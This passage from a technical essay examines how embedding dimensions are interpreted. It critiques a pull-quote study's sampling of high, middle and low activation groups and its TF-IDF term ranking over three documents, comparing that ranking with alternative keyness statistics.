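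Abdelhalim and colleagues take this as evidence that high scores come from the structure of the data and not from meaning. Their results support a weaker claim. Shuffled ratings did less than half as well as real ones, and a category is only one of the many properties listed for a concept, so a small drop is not very surprising. Still, the control is good, and it would be easy to add to the pull-quote study by shuffling the labels within each article. By the calculation above, the best dimension should then score about 51.5 per cent.

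### Scoring dimensions by linguistic property

Pull quotes are a vague target, because editors choose sentences for many reasons at once. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* uses narrower targets, such as negation. Saniya Karwa and Navpreet Singh had a language model write 1,000 sentence pairs for each property. One pair for negation is "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". As a control, they added 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences.

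They first tried logistic regression on one dimension at a time, the same test as in the pull-quote study, and found it too crude for most of the contrasts. Their replacement, the Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score, combines three measures, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

EDI = 0.6·W + 0.2·M + 0.2·R

W comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and is high if the activation shifts consistently from the first sentence of a pair to the second. M is the mutual information between the activation, sorted into ten bins, and the sentence's place in the pair. R comes from a logistic regression that starts with all the dimensions and repeatedly drops the least useful until 20 remain. R is the size of the dimension's coefficient, or zero if the dimension was dropped. The researchers weighted W heavily because they judged it a strong predictor of importance.

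Karwa and Singh measured how concentrated each property was by giving a classifier the top-ranked dimension, then the top two, and so on, until it reached 95 per cent of its accuracy with all the dimensions. The table shows how many dimensions the classifier needed in three models.

| Property | Example of the change | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | is red / could be red | 4 | 1 | 16 |
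| Polarity | passed / failed | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Quantity | two / several | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| Negation | is / is not | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Tense | flows / flowed | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Intensifier | easy / surprisingly easy | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Definiteness | the bird / a bird | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Voice | won / was won by | 30 | 1 | 263 |

One dimension is sometimes enough to detect a linguistic property, but results for one embedding model are a poor guide to another. Detecting voice takes 1 dimension in GPT-2, 30 in BERT and 263 in MPNet. For negation in BERT, dimension 544 has the highest EDI score, 0.9987, yet the classifier needed ten more dimensions to get close to its full accuracy. Because the second sentence of each pair contains "not", a dimension that responds only to that word would score as well as one that tracks negation in general.

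The sentences in each control pair are unrelated, so the 25 dimensions that rank highest for these pairs should be more or less arbitrary. In BERT, those 25 dimensions were still enough to distinguish present from past tense with 91.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.75 per cent for all 768. Using the 100 dimensions that ranked lowest for tense was no better than guessing, so not every dimension carries useful information about tense, but enough do that a fairly arbitrary set of 25 can be used to distinguish the two tenses. This fits the conclusion of *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) that linguistic features lie in weighted combinations of dimensions.

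## High, middle and low groups

The three groups let a reader compare text instead of a column of numbers. The top and bottom 2,000 test sentences can show which words go with extreme activations on a dimension, and the middle 4,000 can show what sentences with ordinary activations look like.

The high and low groups each hold 1.4 per cent of the 140,679 test sentences, and all three groups together hold 5.7 per cent. The other 132,679 sentences have no effect on the term list. About half of them lie between the high and middle groups, and the rest lie between the middle and low groups. If activations follow a bell curve, the high group starts about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, while the middle group spans only 0.07 standard deviations.

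### How many pull quotes the high group contains

The bell-curve model used earlier for AUC also gives a rough count of the pull quotes in each group. For dimension 483, an AUC of 65.4 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.56 standard deviations between the two classes. Let t be the cut-off for the high group, in standard deviations above the average negative sentence, and let Q(t) be the share of a standard normal curve above t. The cut-off must leave 2,000 sentences above it:

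135,353 · Q(t) + 5,326 · Q(t − 0.56) = 2,000

The solution is t ≈ 2.23. About 1.3 per cent of the negative sentences and 4.8 per cent of the positive ones score above this, or 1,747 negatives and 253 positives. The table gives the corresponding estimates for the other groups, where "high" means the end with the higher pull-quote probability.

| Group | Sentences | Share of test set (%) | Estimated pull-quote sentences | Share of group (%) |
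|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 1.4 | 253 | 12.7 |
| Middle | 4,000 | 2.8 | 132 | 3.3 |
| Low | 2,000 | 1.4 | 16 | 0.8 |
| In no group | 132,679 | 94.3 | 4,925 | 3.7 |

Pull quotes are over three times as common in the high group as in the whole test set, but they make up only about one in eight of the group's sentences. The group contains fewer than 5 per cent of all the pull quotes. A smaller group wouldn't help much, because under the same model only about a fifth of the top 100 sentences would be pull quotes.

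A word can therefore reach the term list without appearing in any pull quote, so the list describes the dimension rather than the label. To learn about editors, someone could compare the roughly 250 pull quotes in the high group with the other sentences there. The two sets have similar activations, so a word that is much more common in the pull quotes would be evidence of something the dimension misses.

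### AUC within articles, groups across articles

The published AUC compares sentences only with others from the same article, but the groups come from all the articles pooled together. An activation has two parts:

activation = the article's average + the sentence's difference from that average

Adding the same number to the score of every sentence in an article leaves the article's AUC unchanged, so only the second part affects the AUC. Both parts affect which sentences enter the high group.

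Suppose activations across the test set have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the high group starts at about 2.19. Suppose also that a long article on one topic has 100 sentences, whose activations have an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. About 19 of them would enter the high group, compared with one or two from 100 random sentences. Twenty such articles would supply almost a fifth of the group, although they make up less than 1 per cent of the test articles. Their subject words could then rank high even if the dimension was useless for choosing pull quotes from those articles.

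Pooling also changes how much each outlet counts. Every article has equal weight in the average AUC, but an article with more sentences has more chances to enter a group. Articles in *The Intercept* average 98 sentences, compared with 40 in the *National Post*, so *The Intercept* has 8 per cent of the articles in the collection but 16 per cent of the sentences. Some of the political vocabulary in the term lists may come from that difference.

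The estimate of one in eight is probably too high for the same reason. It applies a gap measured within articles to the pooled sentences. If half of the variance in activation came from differences between articles, the gap would shrink from 0.56 to 0.40 standard deviations, and about one sentence in eleven would be a pull quote.

Bohn and Ling do not report how many articles contributed to each group. Most of the published terms, such as "important", "want" and "good", are too general to have come from only a few articles. "Slavery" and "unions", on the list for dimension 262, may have, because one long article could use either word dozens of times.

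### What the split assumes

Naming a dimension after the words at one end works best if meaning changes steadily along the scale, the extremes represent the rest of it, and the groups don't differ in some unrelated way, such as sentence length.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a language model neuron whose activations are hard to explain as a steady change in one property. They are high for text about negation and positive or negative signs, including code that compares and subtracts numbers, and lowest for text about delay or duration, such as "it wasn't until 1817" and "for many years". The phrase about 1817 contains "wasn't" but has an activation of −4.53, so a low activation does not mean that a text contains no negation. Someone who saw only the high end might label the neuron "negation" and wrongly assume that it does.

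Meaning can also change more than once along the scale. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that, in a Llama language model, different concepts tend to occupy different ranges of the same neuron's activations, with limited overlap. If sentences about sport score low on a dimension, those about business score near the middle, and those about politics score high, the term lists for the two ends would miss business. A fourth topic that scored halfway between business and politics would fall outside the high, middle and low groups.

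Some of the evidence that the extremes don't represent the whole scale comes from image models. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations accounted for a very small percentage of its causal effect. The images that produced lower activations were often very different from the top images and could not be reliably predicted from them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that the explanation of a neuron changes with the range of activations used to produce it, and that the network uses several ranges in its decisions.

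The top texts are also only the best matches in the collection. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, tested this with 334 directions inside a language model, each built from texts about a known concept. They searched 10 million tokens of web text for the eight passages that best matched each direction, then asked another model to pick the concept from ten options. The model chose correctly for 61 per cent of the directions. When it was given eight new texts written to match the direction instead, it chose correctly for 96 per cent. The pull-quote groups, with 2,000 sentences, are much larger and so should be less erratic. But a larger group cannot make up for a shortage of texts on a theme that the four news outlets rarely cover.

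Sentence length is a problem because of mean pooling. If the values for different tokens were independent, each with standard deviation s, the average over T tokens would have a standard deviation of

s / √T

The score of an 8-token sentence would then vary twice as much as that of a 32-token sentence. Suppose half the test sentences have 8 tokens, half have 32, and the dimension has nothing to do with length or topic. Short sentences would still make up more than 99 per cent of each of the high and low groups, and long sentences would make up two thirds of the middle group.

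BERT mixes information between tokens, so they are not independent and the actual effect is probably weaker. It would still be consistent with the five short top-scoring sentences that Bohn and Ling print. Length alone predicts pull quotes with an AUC of only 52.9 per cent, so the problem is hard to detect from a dimension's score. Short sentences in a newspaper are often quoted speech, which might explain some of the conversational words on the lists, such as "really", "think" and "don".

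### What the middle group adds

A word list for the middle group could help test these assumptions. A word that was common at one end, less common in the middle and rare at the other would support a gradual scale. A word that was common at both ends and rare in the middle would suggest a side effect of text length. A distinct topic in the middle would show that the dimension has more than two themes.

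Bohn and Ling did not publish the lists for the middle group, so this group affects their results only by lowering the TF-IDF scores of terms that also occur in it. Common words are likely to occur in the middle group because it has twice as many sentences as each end, and possibly longer ones. It therefore helps filter out ordinary news vocabulary, but a random sample of 4,000 sentences might work about as well.

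### Evidence on which examples to use

More recent evidence about sampling comes from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of many directions, called features, with only a few active at once. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) used one to study a BERT model that sorts news articles into four topics. The autoencoder rewrote each token's 768 numbers using 6,144 features, of which eight could be active at a time.

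They show two features whose top examples are much more focused than the lower ones. One feature's strongest activations were all on text about nuclear weapons. Its lower activations were on text about troops, threats and military operations, which seemed to concern international conflict more broadly. The other feature's top examples were about the Space Shuttle, while the lower ones included a space probe, *Star Trek* fans and someone "shuttled" away from neglect. In both cases, a label based on the top examples would be too narrow.

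Kerrigan and colleagues call this pattern common, but they illustrate it with only these two features and do not measure how often it occurs. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tested the pattern on more than 500 features. They had a language model describe each feature from 40 short passages, then checked how well the description distinguished passages where the feature was active from those where it was not. They took equal numbers of active passages from each tenth of the feature's activation range.

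Descriptions based only on the top passages were concise and specific, and they were better at ruling out inactive passages than descriptions based on samples from every tenth of the activation range. But they were worse at recognising weaker activations, and their average accuracy was lower. Some of the descriptions based on the whole range were too broad to mean much.

Another study looked at how much the choice of examples affects the scores that such descriptions receive. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, worked at ETH Zürich with sparse autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. One model described each feature from example passages, and another used the description to predict the feature's activations. The researchers then changed one part of this process at a time:

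- the collection of texts (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the draw of examples (five random sets of ten from the feature's top 100)
- the model that wrote the description (two models)
- the wording of the description (three paraphrases)
- the type of sparse autoencoder (three architectures)

For the first four changes, they measured reliability as the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features:

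reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means that features keep their scores when the condition changes. The paper treats values below 0.5 as poor. The table shows the results for two of the paper's four scoring methods. In "simulation", the scorer predicts how strong each activation is, and in "detection" it predicts only which passages activate the feature.

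| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Detection, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.07 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

(An estimate can fall slightly below zero when a feature's own scores vary as much as scores vary between features.)

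The collection of texts and the draw mattered far more than the architecture. For simulation scores on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50 per cent of the variance, the collection for 38 per cent and the architecture for 2 per cent. The architecture's largest share for any method was 15 per cent, for detection on Apertus.

van der Ben and colleagues list several limits. They used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and had at most 267 features per condition. They call the variance shares approximate because they did not test every combination of conditions. A low figure for the collection of texts may also be partly legitimate, since a feature that responds to computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. They point out, however, that reliability was poor even between the two sources of general web text. They don't claim that the results hold for other scorers, layers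 or architectures.

The scores can vary widely even when the descriptions barely change. For one Pythia feature, five draws gave nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, which the researchers attribute to the passages used for scoring. Chance also has much more influence with ten examples than with 2,000 sentences. For the pull-quote method, the result about the collection of texts is more worrying, because a larger k does not correct for the choice of newspapers.

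Both 2026 studies concern sparse-autoencoder features, which are inactive for most text, whereas an embedding dimension has some value for every sentence, and its low end can be as extreme as its high end. Their results are a reason to check the pull-quote groups, but they don't show how dimension 483 would behave.

### Practical choices

All of the following checks reuse the same embeddings, so they need little computing time.

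Comparing the lists for k = 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 shows which terms remain as k changes. A theme that appears only at k = 500 may be real but limited to the far end of the scale. One that appears only at k = 5,000 is probably too weak to name the dimension after.

Sampling by quantile, with 2,000 sentences taken at random from each of ten equal bands of the sorted list, would cover the whole scale with groups of the original size. As a compromise, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes features using up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the active range. For word lists, it makes sense to keep the bands separate, because mixing them would hide any change along the scale.

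Limiting each article to three or five sentences would prevent one long article from dominating a list. A limit of one is too strict with k = 2,000, since the high group would then need a sentence from 68 per cent of the 2,927 test articles, including many with no extreme activations. Each article's average activation could also be subtracted before sorting, which makes the groups match the AUC more closely. This would also remove any theme that runs evenly through whole articles, so comparing the lists with and without the subtraction would be useful.

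The simplest way to match the groups on length is to sort the sentences into narrow length bands and take the top, middle and bottom of each band in the same proportions as before. All three groups then have almost the same mix of lengths. If "really" and "think" drop off a group's list after this change, they were probably there because that group had more short sentences.

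## Ranking n-grams with TF-IDF over three documents

An n-gram distinguishes a group of texts if it makes up a larger share of that group's words than of the other groups' words. TF-IDF measures something slightly different, and with only three documents the difference can decide which terms come first. The top terms listed for the high group may therefore not be the distinguishing n-grams most readers would assume they are.

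The table gives invented counts for four words that are on the published lists or plausibly could be. In this example, the high and low groups have 20,000 words each and the middle group has 40,000, not counting stop words. The last two columns give rates per 10,000 words.

| Term | High | Middle | Low | Rate in the high group | Rate in the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| said | 300 | 600 | 320 | 150 | 153 |
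| slavery | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| fair | 40 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 1.7 |
| embarrassed | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

"Slavery", "fair" and "embarrassed" distinguish the high group. "Said" doesn't, since it is slightly rarer there than elsewhere.

### The formula with three documents

A TF-IDF score is the product of a term part and a document part. With the sublinear option that Bohn and Ling used, scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*, the manual page for the program, gives the term part as

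1 + ln(count)

where the count is the number of times the term occurs in the group. The library's user guide, scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, gives the document part as

ln((1 + n) / (1 + df)) + 1

Here n is the number of documents and df is the number that contain the term. With n = 3, the document part can take only three values:

| Groups that contain the term | Document part |
|---|---|
| One | ln(4/2) + 1 = 1.693 |
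| Two | ln(4/3) + 1 = 1.288 |
| Three | ln(4/4) + 1 = 1 |

The four example words then get these scores in the high group:

| Term | Term part | Document part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| said | 6.70 | 1 | 6.70 |
| slavery | 3.48 | 1.693 | 5.90 |
| fair | 4.69 | 1 | 4.69 |
| embarrassed | 3.20 | 1.288 | 4.12 |

"Said" comes first, even though it is the only one of the four that doesn't distinguish the group.

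According to *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (2026), a review of the field, a term has more weight the less frequent it is in other documents. But the inverse document frequency part of TF-IDF depends only on whether a term occurs in the other documents, not how often. "Fair" would still score 4.69 in the high group if it occurred 400 times in each of the other two groups.

This matters much less in a collection of thousands of documents, where the number of documents that contain a word is a reasonable guide to how common the word is, and the document part can take thousands of values. With three documents of 2,000 or 4,000 sentences each, nearly every everyday word appears in all three and gets the same weight.

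The "+ 1" at the end of the document part also has a large effect here. *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) defines the classical version as the count multiplied by ln(n/df), which gives a score of zero to any term found in all three groups. Words such as "people", "good" and "important" almost certainly occur in all three, so they could not have reached the published lists without the added 1.

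*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) had already described this problem with two documents. It compared Democrats' and Republicans' speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000, treating all of each party's speeches as one document. The classical formula gave a score of zero to every word that both parties had used, so the top words were ones that only one party had used, such as "bankruptcy" for the Democrats. When the logarithm was removed from the document part, the scores were almost the same as the difference between the two parties' word rates (a correlation of 0.997), and words such as "the" and "to" filled the top of each list. Monroe and colleagues concluded that neither version had clear value for their purpose. The library's formula falls between these two extremes, because a word's score depends partly on its absence from the other groups and partly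 on its frequency.

### When a common word outranks a distinctive one

Suppose one term occurs s times in the high group and nowhere else, and another occurs c times in the high group and at least once in each of the others. The second term ranks higher if

1 + ln(c) > 1.693 · (1 + ln(s))

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

ln(c) > 0.693 + 1.693 · ln(s)

and since e^0.693 is 2, this is the same as

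c > 2 · s^1.693

For s = 10 the threshold is about 99, so a word that appears ten times in the high group and never in the other 6,000 sentences ranks below any word that appears 100 times in the high group and also appears in both other groups. For a term that occurs in two groups, the same steps give a threshold of (4/3) · s^1.288.

| Count in the high group (s) | Threshold if the term is in no other group | Threshold if the term is in one other group |
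|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |
| 10 | 99 | 26 |
| 20 | 319 | 63 |
| 50 | 1,505 | 205 |

Terms that occur in all three groups score 1 + ln(count), so they are ranked by their counts in the high group, regardless of how often they occur in the other two. A term list therefore includes everyday words because they are frequent and rarer words because they are missing from one or both of the other groups.

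"Said" is on three of the five published lists, those for dimensions 483, 262 and 312. It is usually one of the most frequent words in news text after stop-word removal, so a ranking by frequency would include it whatever the dimension tracks. It comes below "people" and "good" on the list for dimension 262 and last of twenty on the list for dimension 312, although in ordinary news reports it is usually much more common than "good". If all of these words occur in all three groups, the lists rank them by count, which would suggest that "said" is listed even though it is unusually rare in these groups.

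Another result in the same study fits this reading. In Bohn and Ling's model trained on single-word counts, the ten words that counted most strongly against a sentence included "called", "argued", "suggested" and "included". Such verbs are typical of a reporter relaying what someone else said. "Said" isn't among the ten, but it is used the same way.

The frequency ranking probably also explains some of the overlap between the lists. It can't explain all of it, because dimensions that rise and fall together would also have overlapping lists.

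Rarer words have a different problem, because a single sentence in another group can change their rank sharply. If "slavery" occurs 12 times in the high group and never in the other two, it scores 5.90, the same as a word that occurs 134 times in the high group and appears in all three. One occurrence in the middle group lowers the score to 4.49, and one more in the low group lowers it to 3.48, the same as any word found in all three that occurs 12 times in the high group. The evidence that "slavery" distinguishes the high group has hardly changed, since the word is still 18 times as frequent there as in the rest.

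This makes the choice of k important. With larger groups, more terms will occur at least once in all three, so plain frequency will determine more of the ranking.

### Length normalisation

After multiplying the two parts, the program rescales each document's scores. By default it divides them by

√(v₁² + v₂² + … )

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the scores of all the terms in that document. If the four example words were the only terms in the high group, this number would be 10.9, and their scores would become 0.62, 0.54, 0.43 and 0.38. Every score in the group is divided by the same positive number, so the order of the terms stays the same.

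Rescaled scores are harder to compare across groups because each group has its own divisor. The middle group has twice as many sentences and probably many more different terms, so its divisor is larger. A term that occurs at the same rate in the middle and high groups could therefore have a lower rescaled score in the middle group. This step is best turned off before subtracting one group's scores from another's.

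### What the program does to the text first

The order of the steps before counting affects which terms can appear. The program lowercases the text, discards punctuation and single characters, and then deletes stop words before it forms n-grams.

Three of the sentences that the one-feature classifiers scored highest show the effect:

| Sentence | Words that remain |
|---|---|
| You are the boss of what you put out there. | boss |
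| It sounds [easy enough] but it was really difficult. | sounds, easy, really, difficult |
| That type of unstructured schedule isn't for everyone, but I love it. | type, unstructured, schedule, isn, love |

The first sentence advises a reader about taking responsibility, but contributes only one word to the analysis. The third produces the term "isn love", although its speaker loves the schedule. Because the words between them have been removed, neighbouring words in a term can come from different clauses, as they probably do in "think important".

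Stop-word removal treats negation inconsistently. "This isn't fair" becomes "isn fair" because the stop list doesn't contain "isn", but "this is not fair" becomes "fair" because the list contains both "is" and "not". A sentence with "don't want" adds one to the counts for both "want" and "don want", so the presence of "want" on three lists doesn't show whether people wanted something or were refusing it.

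Pronouns are on the stop list, and quotation marks are removed with all other punctuation, so neither can appear on a term list, even though both help to predict pull quotes.

The stop list has a poor reputation, and even its distributors warn of "several known issues" in the program's manual page and advise users to consider an alternative. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018) traced its history in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*. A contributor copied it in 2010 from a research group in Glasgow, at first without attribution, and the maintainers no longer knew how the words had been chosen. It originally included "computer", which a developer removed in 2011, and "fify", a typo for "fifty" that remained until 2015.

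Nothman and colleagues also found that the list doesn't match the way the library splits words. It contains "hasnt", which the library never produces from "hasn't", and lacks "ve", which the library does produce from "we've". Some other choices are hard to defend. The list includes "very" but not "really", and "has" but not "does". It also includes "cry" and "system". In a study of news, deleting "system" reduces "justice system" and "health system" to "justice" and "health".

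A different stop list would give different results. Nothman and colleagues compared 52 English stop lists, which together contain 2,066 different words. Only 64 of these words are on more than 80 per cent of the lists, and 1,396 are on fewer than 10 per cent.

The stop list also removes words that matter for pull quotes. In Bohn and Ling's single-word model, "nothing", "seem" and "seems" were among the ten words that counted most strongly in favour of a sentence. All three are on the stop list, so they could not appear on a term list, however strongly a dimension responded to them.

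Monroe and colleagues have a more basic objection to stop lists. They argue that words such as "the" reach the top of a ranking because they are frequent, so deleting them only moves the next most frequent words up. In the Senate speeches they studied, "Senate" moved up and counted as a Democratic word by chance. "Said" is probably a similar case in the pull-quote lists. Monroe and colleagues also point out that a stop list deletes "her", which is almost certainly a political word in a debate about abortion.

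The manual page suggests another way to remove common words, by dropping any term found in more than a set share of the documents, with a cut-off between 70 and 100 per cent. This is reasonable for a large collection, but with three documents, a 70 per cent cut-off would drop every term that occurs in all three, including "fair" along with "said".

### Statistics that compare the groups

Several other statistics use the counts from the middle and low groups. Below, a is a term's count in the high group, and b is its count in the other two groups combined. N and M are the corresponding total word counts (20,000 and 60,000 in the example).

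The simplest is the odds ratio. A word's odds are its count divided by the count of all other words, and the odds ratio is

(a / (N − a)) / (b / (M − b))

This is 12.0 for "fair", 27.0 for "embarrassed", and 0.98 for "said". It is infinite for "slavery" because b is zero. The measure is weak when counts are small. In the Senate speeches, the odds of a Republican using "baby" or "babies" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense given how the two parties argued. The ratio for "April" was 7.4, which presumably means very little.

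People often deal with this by setting a minimum count. *ThaiTrees* (Rutherford and Thientong, 2026) used the log odds ratio to find the words typical of news, Wikipedia, speech and social media in a collection of 342 million Thai words. It kept only words that occurred at least 10,000 times in both the target category and the rest of the collection, and that appeared in more than ten of the target category's documents. The lists were sensible, with words for "police" and "case" near the top for news. In the pull-quote data, any minimum that applied to both groups would delete "slavery" and every other term found only in the high group.

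Choi, Aiello and colleagues (2020), in *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships*, set the minimum differently. Their dimensions are qualities such as support or romance that people had labelled in sentences, so they are unlike the coordinates of an embedding, but they also needed n-grams that were typical of each one. They kept n-grams that occurred at least ten times in the training data as a whole, then ranked them by

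ln(share of the labelled sentences' words) − ln(share of all words)

In the three-group example, this value can't exceed ln(4), or 1.39, because the high group has a quarter of all the words. Any term found only in the high group, such as "slavery", would reach that maximum. "Thank you" was one of the most useful n-grams for detecting support, but with the settings from the pull-quote study, the program would have reduced it to "thank".

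#### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues prefer to add a small imaginary count to each word and then divide by the uncertainty of the result. The imaginary counts are called a Dirichlet prior. If α is the extra count for one word and α₀ is the total for all words, the difference in log-odds is

δ = ln[(a + α) / (N + α₀ − a − α)] − ln[(b + α) / (M + α₀ − b − α)]

Its variance is roughly

1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α)

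and the final score, z, is δ divided by the square root of the variance. Dividing by the uncertainty pushes down words with few occurrences. The extra counts prevent infinite values, and they pull δ towards zero when there is little evidence.

The prior can give every word the same α, or α can depend on how common each word is in general. In the Senate speeches, a prior with the same α for every word still left "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" among the top twenty Republican words. A prior based on Senate speech about all topics replaced them with words such as "alive", "infant" and "brutal", without the need for a stop list.

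Researchers still used this method in 2026. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of explanations for the behaviour of automated vehicles, compares each driving context with all the others combined, which is the natural way to compare three groups. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) compares the feedback that language models wrote on the same student essays when the prompts described the students differently. It keeps words that occur at least 30 times and have a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96.

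A z cut-off of 1.96 lets through about 5 per cent of words by chance when the groups don't differ. For a vocabulary of 10,000 terms, that would be about 500 false results, so in the pull-quote data it makes more sense to rank words by z than to apply a cut-off.

#### Log-likelihood, class-based TF-IDF and differences between ends

Log-likelihood keyness, which Ted Dunning introduced to text analysis in 1993, compares the counts with those expected if the word were equally common everywhere:

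G² = 2 · [a · ln(a/E₁) + b · ln(b/E₂)]

With these group sizes, E₁ is a quarter of the word's total count and E₂ is three quarters. For "slavery", the expected counts are 3 and 9. The term for b is zero when b is zero, so G² is 2 · 12 · ln(12/3), or 33.3. G² is positive whether the word is more or less common than expected in the high group, so finding the direction requires a separate comparison of the rates.

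Rutherford and Thientong chose the odds ratio over log-likelihood because, they say, log-likelihood favours words that are frequent in the target even if they are frequent everywhere. This is overstated, since a word with equal rates gets a G² near zero, but a small difference in a very common word can produce a large G². If "said" occurred 400 times in the high group instead of 300, it would be only 30 per cent more frequent there than elsewhere. Its G² would be 19.0, the same as that of "embarrassed", which is 27 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

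Class-based TF-IDF comes from BERTopic, a program that clusters texts by their embeddings and describes each cluster with a list of words. It replaces the number of documents that contain a term with the term's total count, f:

count in the group · ln(1 + A/f)

Here A is the average number of words per group, about 26,700 in the example. Ahmed and colleagues define a similar score, TF-ICF, which multiplies the count by the logarithm of the collection's total word count divided by f.

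The last alternative is to subtract the low group's TF-IDF score from the high group's. Gomez and colleagues did something similar with Amazon reviews, averaging over many reviews at each end. With one document per end and no length normalisation, the difference for a term found in all three groups is ln(high count / low count).

The table shows these statistics for the same four words. For the log-odds scores, each word's prior is proportional to its share of all three groups combined, and the priors sum to an α₀ of 1,000 or 8,000 words.

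| Statistic | said | slavery | fair | embarrassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, high group | 6.70 | 5.90 | 4.69 | 4.12 |
| Class-based TF-IDF | 939 | 92 | 251 | 71 |
| TF-IDF, high minus low | −0.06 | 5.90 | 3.00 | 4.12 |
| Log-likelihood (G²) | 0.1 | 33.3 | 66.6 | 19.0 |
| Log-odds z, α₀ = 1,000 | −0.3 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Log-odds z, α₀ = 8,000 | −0.3 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 3.2 |

Class-based TF-IDF still ranks "said" first. It gives "said" a lower weight than the other words (3.1, compared with 6.3 for "fair"), but the count for "said" is so much higher that it outweighs the difference. Replacing the count with 1 + ln(count) would move "said" to the bottom. Even then, a word spread evenly over the groups, with counts of 40, 80 and 40, would score 24.0, nearly as much as "embarrassed" at 25.2.

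Ranking by the difference between the ends correctly puts "said" last but favours rare words. A word that occurred three times in the high group and nowhere else would score 3.55, ahead of "fair", which is split 40 to 2. Log-likelihood and log-odds both rank "fair" first, which is the most sensible choice because there is much more evidence for it.

The z-score of "slavery" rises from 2.1 to 3.4 when the prior becomes larger, which moves it from below "embarrassed" to above it. Because "slavery" never appears outside the high group, almost all of its estimated variance comes from the imaginary count. Monroe and colleagues derived the variance formula for counts much larger than the prior, so the exact rank of such a word doesn't mean much. Anyone who uses this method on the pull-quote groups should try two or three priors and see which terms keep their ranks.

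Both statistics also treat every occurrence of a word as separate evidence, although words tend to come in bursts. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of "vote" and "candidate", which occur often in articles about elections and rarely in others. If all twelve uses of "slavery" came from one article, the evidence would be closer to one observation than to twelve. Rutherford and Thientong's rule that a word must occur in more than ten documents is a simple way to guard against this. For groups of 2,000 sentences, a minimum of three to five articles would probably be enough.

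Comparing the high group with the other two combined can also favor words that are just as frequent in the low group. A word with counts of 40, 8 and 40 in the high, middle and low groups is 2.5 times as frequent in the high group as in the other two combined. It might just be common in short sentences, since mean pooling tends to push short sentences to both ends. Comparing the high group with the middle and low groups separately, and ranking words by the smaller of the two z-scores, would put such a word near the bottom.

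*Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates a z-score for each word on two benchmarks and ranks words by the lower of the two, so a word must distinguish the groups in both benchmarks to rank high. The pull-quote study could do the same with its newspapers. A word that distinguished the high group in both the *National Post* and *The Intercept* would be less likely to reflect the interests of one newsroom.

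Monroe and colleagues also offer a prior that sets the difference for most words to exactly zero. On Senate speeches that congratulated sports teams, where the parties had no reason to disagree, it found only a handful of words with very small differences. TF-IDF can't show that groups barely differ. It would still produce twenty terms, most of them common words, if the test sentences were split into three groups at random. But this prior takes much more computation, and the simpler z-scores are adequate for ranking.

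### What TF-IDF has in its favour

TF-IDF is quick, and the user doesn't have to choose a prior, a comparison group or a minimum count. A few lines of code rank the n-grams in all three groups. A researcher who wants a first look at 768 dimensions may reasonably accept some misplaced words.

TF-IDF is also less vulnerable to rare words than an odds ratio. A term that occurs once in the high group and nowhere else scores only 1.69, close to the score of a word that occurs twice there and also appears in the other two documents. In the Senate data, log-odds without the correction for uncertainty produced lists full of odd words such as "bankruptcy" and "Chinese". The published pull-quote lists contain some dull words but few odd ones.

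A rarer term that reaches the list because it is missing from the other groups is unlikely to be there by luck. Suppose the twentieth place requires a score of 5.1. A word found in every group needs 60 occurrences to get that score, while a term found only in the high group needs eight. If the term were equally common everywhere and each occurrence were independent, the chance of all eight falling in the high group, which has a quarter of the text, would be about 1 in 65,000. Occurrences come in bursts, so the real chance is higher, but words such as "slavery" and "embarrassed" are still better evidence about a dimension than "good" or "people".

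TF-IDF also has theoretical support. Ahmed and colleagues statistically compare a model in which a word occurs at a constant rate with one in which it occurs in bursts, and show that two common variants of TF-IDF appear in the formula for that comparison. In a simulated collection, the resulting statistic had a correlation of 0.93 with the sum of a word's TF-IDF scores. They also built a new term weighting from it, which classified 80 per cent of newsgroup posts correctly, compared with 81 per cent for TF-IDF. On news stories both reached 94 per cent, although TF-IDF did noticeably better on the rarest categories.

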